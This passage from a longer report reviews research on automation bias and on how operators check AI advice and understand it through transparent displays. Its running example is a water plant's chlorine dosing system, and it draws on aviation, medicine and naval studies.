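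The numbers from the meta-analysis transfer less well to AI systems. In the meta-analysis, recovery meant doing the whole task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. An AI system may instead keep running and produce plausible but wrong results, with no signal that the operator should take over. Kanaan and Donmez, whose review Skraaning and Jamieson summarise, classified 93 automation failures in research on road vehicles. Only two studies used what they called systemic failures, such as automation that works as designed but in conditions its designers had not planned for. The dosing system that relies on a dead river sensor is roughly this kind of failure, for which there is the least experimental evidence.

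Laboratory results may also understate how well experienced operators perform. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who has run such experiments, acknowledges that they usually make the automation fail at random, so participants cannot learn when to expect trouble. He has seen people in aviation and defence learn this. A water operator might discover that the dosing system's advice is poor after heavy rain and watch it closely then. An update could make that knowledge out of date, so the plant would have to test the updated system as if it were a new machine.

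A conversational AI system can easily blur the line between analysing information and choosing an action, because one answer can contain both a summary of the river data and a chlorine dose. The manager can separate the two by having the system report chlorine use and leave the dose to the operator. The 2026 study of the assistant SERA offers some support for this arrangement, since participants who made their own decisions with its help were more accurate, though slower. However, that finding concerns routine performance, and the case for keeping the operator involved depends on what happens when the system is wrong.

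Organisations do not always use such evidence when they choose. Endsley and Sasangohar write that pressure to meet schedules leads companies to skip human-factors work in the mistaken belief that this is cheaper or faster. They also repeat other researchers' charge that Tesla ignored the extensive research on how automation harms drivers' performance. At the water plant, the break-even calculation depends most on the new AI system's failure rate, which is also the figure the manager knows least about. That favours starting with the trend display or the recommended dose, and counting failures through at least one wet season before letting the system set doses by itself.

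## Getting operators to check the machine's advice

If the manager keeps the recommended dose and leaves the decision to the operator, the town depends on her to reject a bad recommendation. Her approval protects the town only if she first makes a check that could reveal the error. On the wet afternoon she would have to open the river reading, notice that it is two hours old, and compare the chlorine going into the water with what is left at the outlet. Researchers call this verification, which means looking at the independent information needed to confirm or reject advice before acting on it.

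### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias affects decisions, unlike complacency, which is a failure of monitoring. The operator follows the machine's advice, or misses what it does not flag, without weighing the other information available. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the chlorine alarm breaks and she misses the falling reading on her own screen. She makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, as when she accepts a dose that the AI system calculated from the failed river sensor.

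The two problems overlap when she accepts a dose without opening any other reading, because she is then also monitoring the machine too little. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on using AI in safety-critical design, summarises a 2010 review of both problems by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They found that the problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that training alone does not prevent the errors.

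A wrong decision that follows wrong advice does not prove automation bias, because the operator might have made the same mistake without the advice, or might have checked thoroughly and found the evidence ambiguous. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs a group that works without advice and a record of what each person looked at.

### Recording what people look at

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had both. Their participants supervised AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurs, such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor. An alarm then comes on, and the participant has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute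 the repair takes. Meanwhile, the participant has to log the carbon dioxide reading every 60 seconds and click on an icon whenever it appears.

Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on one, which then appears for ten seconds, so the computer records everything each participant opens. For each fault, the researchers worked out which steps a person needed to settle the diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, harder ones needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings and two test interventions. The verification score is the share of these steps that a participant completed between the alarm and the first repair order.

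The water plant could calculate the same score from its screen records. If an operator needs the age of the river reading, the trend in chlorine use and the outlet reading to judge a dose, and she opens two of them before accepting the dose, she scores 67%. The score is better evidence of how she used information than her answer when asked whether she checked.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for half a day and then worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second group's aid named the fault, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The researchers told participants with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong.

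When the aid was right, participants who had one diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while those without one diagnosed about 91% correctly. When it was wrong, 6 of 14 participants followed the aid that only named the fault, 7 of 14 followed the one that listed actions, and 5 of 14 followed the one that carried them out. The fault was not hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 participants without an aid got it right.

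There was little in the verification scores to suggest this would happen. On the correctly diagnosed faults, participants with an aid completed an average of 93.5% of the necessary verification steps. Over time they sensibly stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. The only serious omission was on the hardest faults, where participants with the most automated aid tended to skip the test interventions. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

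People who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. People who missed it spent the same time as before. Manzey and colleagues suspected that this second group still went through the checks but had stopped taking in what they saw.

### Three routes to a commission error

To test that suspicion, they ran a second experiment with 88 students, using only the most automated aid. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong, the simulation stopped and the participant answered questions about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how those readings were related. This resembles a SAGAT freeze timed to the moment of decision.

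Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower than normal. The last person reported the contradictory evidence correctly but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall what they had checked.

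An operator can therefore make a commission error by not looking at the evidence, by looking without taking it in, or by seeing it and discounting it. In the first two cases the operator lacks level 1 awareness, while in the third the operator has adequate awareness and makes a bad decision. From a record of opened screens, the water plant can identify only the operators who did not look. To find the others, it has to ask operators what they saw.

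The count for discounting may be too low because participants answered the questions after choosing. Some may have seen a low flow, dismissed it, and then remembered it as normal because that fitted their choice. Eleven errors are also too few to estimate how common each route is in general.

Half of the participants in this experiment saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 participants (4.5%) followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.5%) who had never seen it fail. The group that saw the early failure also completed more of the necessary checks (97.4% against 92.0%). Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after that failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they still did nearly all the checks afterwards. The difference in errors is statistically fragile, because an exact test gives a p-value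 just under 0.05.

Manzey and colleagues report that in two simulation experiments by Bahner and others, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Most of those who did had not checked it properly, and the tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail in training. Such a wide range for similar tasks suggests that no single figure describes how often people follow bad advice.

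Seeing more correct diagnoses did not make participants more likely to make the error. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 made it after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty. But the session lasted at most about two hours, and a water operator may see correct advice for months.

### Pilots and ice

Advice about what to do may mislead people more than information about what is happening. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice in flight. Ice can build up on the wings or the tailplane, and the right response depends on where it is. One aid reported where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do.

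Pilots made many more good decisions with an aid than without one when its information was correct, but did worse with it when the information was wrong. This was mainly because they followed the aid even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop in performance was larger with the aid that recommended an action. Ericka Rovira and colleagues later found the same pattern in a study of military command decisions.

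The AutoCAMS experiment found no such difference between aids, but it had only 14 people in each group and each person saw only one wrong diagnosis, so it could have detected only a very large difference. These results give some support to the rule that aids should stop short of recommending actions. They also show the rule's limits, because pilots whose aid only reported where the ice was still did worse than unaided pilots when the report was wrong.

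### Doctors with wrong advice from AI systems

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model (an AI system that produces text). For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

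Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones in three of six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

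*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice, while correct advice helped them a great deal.

Experience only partly protects doctors from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. A system that is wrong in 30%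 of cases is much less reliable than a hospital would accept, but radiologists who met errors less often might also be less prepared for them.

Doctors can also see a case correctly and still follow bad advice about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors rated how suspicious breast images looked and then chose what to do for the patient. When the AI estimate was wrong but the trainees had put the image in the right category, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the right plan despite a wrong category in 4.3%. This resembles the discounting route, which was rare in AutoCAMS, so how often each route occurs probably depends on the task. A test of what operators perceived can therefore miss the harm from bad advice.

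Some studies find that people treat AI advice with suspicion. In breast screening, two readers often examine each image in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read images after an AI system with second readers who read them after a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI system. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the system had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI system (80.8% against 85.0%), largely because it raised more false alarms.

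A trial in ordinary clinics also found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, and the classifier did little better than chance. This is weak evidence about errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors.

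Motivation may explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing something close to their real work showed weak bias or none. The trial in Pakistan is some evidence that bias also occurs outside the laboratory, since its doctors were making diagnoses, although their patients were fictional.

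### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person delegates a step, such as a multiplication, but keeps thinking about the problem.

They gave 1,372 people in three experiments seven reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

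In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the problems. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. About half of its answers were wrong, yet people with access rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for people without it. The table gives the percentage of problems that people answered correctly in this experiment and in the third, which had 450 participants. In the third, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right.

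| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The figure of 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. A comparison with people who had no assistant is more informative. In the first experiment, participants whose assistant was wrong scored 14.3 percentage points lower than those without one. They consulted it on about half of the problems, so their scores fell by about 27 points when they consulted it, if it had no effect when they didn't.

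Shaw and Nave argue that surrender goes beyond automation bias because people stop deliberating altogether. The experiments do not establish this, because they recorded answers, confidence and use of the assistant but not what people thought about. They therefore cannot separate someone who accepted an answer without reading it from someone who followed the explanation and found it convincing. The AutoCAMS researchers could make such distinctions because they recorded which readings people opened and asked them about those readings afterwards.

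Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, asked 780 employed adults in Türkiye to judge AI recommendations in 24 scenarios from ordinary office work. People who scored well on standard tests of reasoning, memory and attention judged the recommendations better. Self-reported knowledge of AI and trust in it predicted performance less well. A manager choosing water operators should therefore test whether they catch bad recommendations, rather than rely on a questionnaire about how careful they are with AI.

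### Letting operators see the machine fail

The best evidence for showing operators the machine's failures comes from AutoCAMS, where operators who saw one early failure made fewer errors later. Warnings seem to do much less. The students in the first AutoCAMS experiment got an explicit warning, and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of instruction, but wrong advice still misled many of them.

People can learn from an AI system's errors only if they find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult two-choice questions with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later relied on the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. When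 they did not see the answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

The water operator sees the effect of each dose in the outlet reading after 40 minutes, but an operator who accepts advice about when to replace a pump may wait years to learn whether it was good. The plant can use a simulator to give operators wrong recommendations and then show them which reading would have revealed each error. The errors should have several causes, since learning about a failed river sensor may not prepare an operator for a faulty forecast. The plant should also count how often operators reject good advice afterwards, because people sometimes abandon useful systems after seeing them make mistakes.

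### Asking for a judgement first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that in one-off decisions they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. At the water plant, the operator would enter her own estimate of the dose before seeing the recommendation. To do so, she would have to work out how much chlorine the water is using, the comparison she can otherwise skip.

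Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing functions all failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier work, the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. A tired operator who has to enter an estimate 144 times a day may type in the current dose instead of making one.

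*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports on 77 people who completed three tasks with a language model whose answers contained planted errors. Those who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the model's answer and then work more independently. Those who adopted the errors kept returning to the model's answers. Some had doubts and asked the model follow-up questions, but ended up believing it. Asking a system to defend its advice doesn't verify it, because the answer comes from the same source as the error.

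### Making the evidence cheap to inspect

People check less when checking is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. Printing the age of the river reading beside the dose would help the water operator more than a paragraph justifying the dose.

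Adding more material to the advice can make people more willing to follow it without making them much better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. In one condition, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. If we count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm, as in the true-or-false test at the water plant, d′ is 0.31 in the first condition and 0.38 in the second. People were therefore almost equally poor at telling good advice from bad in both conditions.

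Designers can also replace the recommendation with evidence that helps people reason. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, showed 25 intensive-care physicians different AI-derived information about patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. These cues included unusual features of the case and what colleagues had done. Some cues led physicians to consider alternatives, and others helped them resolve contradictions. The study examined how physicians reason and did not establish whether the cues would lead them to choose better treatments.

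### Stating confidence and holding people responsible

A machine that indicates how likely it is to be wrong lets operators focus their checks on the advice most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors who had AI training. The recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1 this time, and as in the earlier trial, three of the six contained serious errors. Half the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw an accuracy rating for each case, with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

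The rating in that trial was the average of ratings from three different language models, so it gave the doctors a partly independent second opinion. A system's own statement of confidence might work less well. The dosing system, for example, does not detect that its river sensor is dead, so its stated confidence would not drop. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites one study in which stating a model's uncertainty reduced over-reliance, and others in which it helped people notice unreliable advice or led them to think more carefully. In the workplace scenarios, however, Mizrak and colleagues did not find the effects they had expected from the AI system's stated confidence. Their evidence on this point is weak because each scenario had a fixed confidence level, so the effect of confidence could not be separated from other differences between the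 scenarios.

Accountability is the most popular remedy and has some of the thinnest evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. The closest test here is the third Wharton experiment, where payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. But they also made people better at solving the problems unaided. Participants scored 11.7 points lower with a wrong assistant than with no assistant when they had no payment or feedback, and 18.7 points lower when they had both, so there is no sign that the harm shrank. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback.

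Making people responsible for checking achieves even less when they lack the time or information to do it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Amazon has told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This rule settles who is responsible for a fault, but the senior engineer still needs a way to find it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* similarly points out that a logged approval does not establish that the approved work was correct.

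### When checking everything costs too much

Suppose that a full check of a dose takes the operator 5 minutes and catches 80% of wrong recommendations, that 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and that in 2% of cases the check leads her to reject a good dose, which costs the equivalent of 30 minutes. Checking pays when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected cost:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

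Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from an uncaught error, c the time a check takes, f the chance of wrongly rejecting good advice, and R the resulting loss. With these figures, the right side is about 5.6 minutes and p × d is 0.0008, so checking every dose is worthwhile if the loss from an uncaught error is equivalent to more than 7,000 minutes, or about 117 hours, of the operator's time.

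A dose that makes a town ill does far more harm than that, so by the formula every dose is worth checking. But 144 checks a day would take 12 hours, and the operator also has to look after the tank and the pumps. She could check only the doses that come with a warning sign, such as rain upstream, an old river reading or a large change from the last dose. If these make up a tenth of all recommendations and contain 80% of the errors, checking them takes 72 minutes a day, and each check is worthwhile if an uncaught error does harm equivalent to more than about 15 hours of her time. For the other nine-tenths, the threshold is about 525 hours.

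A better screen can save as much time as selective checks. If the operator could compare the necessary readings in 30 seconds, checking all 144 doses would also take 72 minutes, and she would miss fewer errors. Selective checks also require somebody to know the warning signs in advance. Checking a few of the remaining doses at random each day would help the plant discover kinds of errors that nobody expected.

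Checks can also do harm when the person is a worse judge than the machine. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejected advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those trials. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right in only 63.9% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from 2024. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and those with a language model scored 76% against 74% for those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA that generalises from such findings, arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms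 people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together.

In these comparisons, the person and the machine have much the same information. On the wet afternoon, the water operator can have information the dosing system lacks, because she can know that it has started to rain and that the river reading is two hours old. Her check is most useful in such cases, and least useful when she would only repeat the machine's calculation from the same data.

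Checking less often also erodes skill over time, as Bainbridge described. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The paper also models an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of errors. With a more informative automated checker, people and machine together detected 99.3% of errors instead of 86.8%, but the organisation stopped paying for routine practice. When the checker first failed, its staff caught only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in an organisation with the weaker checker. These figures are illustrative and rest on assumed values. The formula above leaves out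 this loss of skill, since it counts the cost of each check but not the practice it provides.

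## Showing operators what the system is doing and what it will do next

Checking a dose is slow for the water operator because she has to open separate pages for the river, the chlorine pumps and the outlet, then do the subtraction in her head. A better display could bring the readings together and do the subtraction for her. It could also show how the AI system reached its recommendation, what result it predicts and its confidence level. Researchers call this transparency.

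### Endsley's design principles

Endsley and Debra Jones (not the Jones who co-wrote the 1997 Air Force report) turned the theory of situation awareness into design principles in their book *Designing for Situation Awareness*. One principle is to organise displays around the operator's goals. Plants often organise screens by equipment, with one page for the river and another for the outlet, although the operator needs facts from both to keep the water safe. The goal chart from the task analysis shows which facts belong together. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) warns that if designers skip this analysis, operators build awareness more slowly and may make errors later because the display lacks information they need.

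Displays should also show what the data mean and where they are heading, so that operators don't have to work this out from raw numbers. If the plant plots the chlorine dose and the outlet reading as two lines on one graph, the gap between them is the chlorine that the water is using up, and the operator can see it widen without subtracting. This technique, called ecological interface design, makes important relationships visible at a glance. The graph can also extend the outlet line to show when the reading is projected to reach the minimum.

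An operator working on one goal should still be able to see the state of the others. A strip along the top of every page could show the tank level, the pumps and the outlet, so that an operator dealing with a pump still sees the chlorine fall. The strip should be selective. To reduce overload, the National Academies committee recommends fitting each display to the needs of one role, with filters that let people call up information from a colleague's role.

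Operators also need to see which mode the system is in and where its abilities end. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes how Boeing 737 MAX pilots lacked this information. The aircraft had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed the software would never need a pilot's attention, left it out of the flight manual, and gave pilots no way to tell when it was active. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor activated the software and the pilots struggled against it.

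Designers do not need to display everything a system does. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from watching it work. But before hiding a function, a designer should find out what the operator would see and could do if the function received a wrong input.

### A naval system and a patient monitor

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter. The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers found that experienced officers periodically lost track of the situation when using the ships' existing systems. They built a prototype decision support system with six modules, which combined data for the officers instead of only listing it. One module, for example, laid out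 the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* describes a test in which eight expert Navy teams used their current system either alone or with the prototype decision support system added. With the prototype, teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical ships and aircraft early in the scenario, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

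The drop in clarifying messages suggests that officers already had information they would otherwise have asked for. The increase in defensive actions matters more because it concerns what the teams decided. It would be more convincing with a count of actions against harmless aircraft, such as the one the Vincennes crew shot down, because a system that merely made crews quicker to act would also increase defensive actions against real threats.

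Anaesthetists usually follow a patient's vital signs as separate numbers and curves. David Tscholl, an anaesthetist in Zurich, and his colleagues developed Visual Patient, an animated figure that presents the same vital signs through its colours, shape and movements. In an experiment they published in 2018, anaesthetists saw a monitor for three or ten seconds and then reported the patient's vital signs. They reported more vital signs correctly with the figure than with a conventional monitor. The experiment directly measured level 1 awareness, but it does not show that anaesthetists then treat patients better. The figure also shows only categories such as low, normal and high, so anaesthetists still need the numbers for finer decisions.

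Many design projects do not measure awareness. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen developed with eight perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. Five of them tested the finished prototype, succeeded at 84% of the tasks and judged it compatible with their work. This is useful evidence that people can operate the screen, but the study did not measure whether it helped them understand a patient's condition better.

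### What to show about an AI agent

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the best-known model of what a display should show about an AI agent, for the US Army. Its three levels describe the information on the display, not the operator's awareness. The table applies them to the dosing system on the wet afternoon, when it is still using a river reading from before the rain.

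| Transparency level | What the display shows about the agent | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed action | Recommends keeping the dose at 2.0 milligrams per litre |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | River water is clean, so it will use up 0.9 milligrams |
| 3 | The result it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The outlet will read 1.1 milligrams |

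An operator who sees all three levels can find the error in two ways. She knows it is raining, so the stated reason looks doubtful, and the outlet reads 0.8, so the prediction is already wrong. With level 1 alone, she would see only a normal dose.

The levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that, when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted result. They also say that transparency should not always raise trust, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. They expected more information to increase the operator's workload, though simple, integrated graphics could offset some of the increase.

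Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model level by level. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended a preferred plan and a second plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of the eight missions at each level, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the preferred plan wrong.

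According to the National Academies committee, showing participants the agent's reasons raised their acceptance rate for good plans by 11% and their rejection rate for bad ones by 12%. Also showing the agent's uncertainty raised the rejection rate for bad plans by a further 14%, but the acceptance rate for good ones by only 2%. Neither workload nor response time increased.

If these figures are percentage points, adding the reasons produced about 0.9 more correct decisions per eight missions (5 × 0.11 + 3 × 0.12), and adding uncertainty produced another 0.5. The benefit of showing uncertainty depended on how often the agent was wrong. If the agent were wrong once in 100 missions, the same gain in rejecting bad plans would prevent only 0.14 errors per 100 missions, though that might still be worthwhile if each error had very serious consequences.

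The experiment did not measure situation awareness, which the model is supposed to support, and it had no condition without any transparency. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of the model up to 2020 and found that researchers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays. They concluded that the evidence was too inconsistent to count as validation.

### What other transparency experiments found

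van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Nine measured awareness. Some of these found an improvement and others found no effect, but none found a decline. One experiment found a gain with SAGAT but not with the self-rating scale SART, so some of the null results may reflect weak measurement.

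Only two of the experiments found higher workload. In one, people looked at the displays for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. Benefits appeared mainly when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in, rather than when they only watched. Participants in 12 of the 17 experiments were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

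Later evidence is somewhat more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, moderately improved their speed, and raised their awareness. It also made them depend more on the automation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship navigators interpreted information from a system that steers ships to avoid collisions. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in this setting, but not workload.

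Tests with licensed nuclear operators suggest that the benefit depends on what the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full reactor simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of small automatic devices, such as controllers and protection systems, next to the equipment they acted on. Operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and found the work less complex. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken and visual messages identified both the failed equipment and the cause of the failure.

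In the third experiment, a single automatic system ran the whole start-up of the plant. New displays showed its current step, its past and planned actions and any alerts. Operators' awareness and workload did not change, and they did not respond better to disturbances. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information. The new displays may have drawn their attention away from the reactor, although the experiment does not prove this. At the water plant, a detailed page about the dosing system could also make the operator slower to notice a falling tank level. Showing the age of the river reading beside the dose is safer than asking her to watch another page.

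### Why people may agree more without catching more errors

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they chose the better of two unmanned vehicles. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The less transparent display showed how much weight the adviser gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The more transparent one also showed which conditions, such as rain, the adviser accounted for and how it calculated each vehicle's scores.

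With more transparency, students accepted more of the good advice, decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the bad advice. Tatasciore and Loft found a similar pattern in earlier experiments, in which transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

The errors were visible on the more transparent display. If the adviser had overlooked rain, for instance, its graph had no rain symbol. To notice this, a student had to compare the graph with the map, and a tidy graph may have given them little reason to do so. Designers can have the display make this comparison for the operator. At the water plant, the screen could show the predicted outlet reading of 1.1 next to the actual 0.8 and highlight the difference.

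### Showing uncertainty

Endsley and Debra Jones distinguish four sources of uncertainty, as the National Academies committee explains. Data can be missing, old or contradictory, like the river reading. The system may misinterpret good data, for example by blaming the river when a faulty pump is lowering the chlorine. Its projection may be wrong because nobody knows when the rain will stop. Even with a good projection, the chosen dose may not have the intended result. A single confidence figure combines all four and doesn't show the operator which one to investigate.

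The 2024 experiment also tested simple confidence labels. For about half of the students, the adviser marked each recommendation as "highly" confident (90% likely to be right) or "somewhat" confident (60%). When confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice, so they were no better at telling the two apart. Overall, they did no better than students without labels.

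Arithmetic helps explain this. If half the advice carries each label, a student who accepts all of it is right 75% of the time. A student who rejects all the less confident advice is right on 90% of the more confident advice and 40% of the rest, or 65% overall. So the labels could help only if they led students to check the less confident advice well. The students had no other task, though, and labels might be more useful to a busy operator who has to choose what to check.

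The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice, in which advice was right 89% of the time at high confidence and 25% at low confidence. If high- and low-confidence advice were equally common and rejecting bad advice always gave the right answer, a pilot who accepted all advice would be right 57% of the time, and one who rejected all low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time. Pilots who saw changing confidence levels were less prone to automation bias, though many reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

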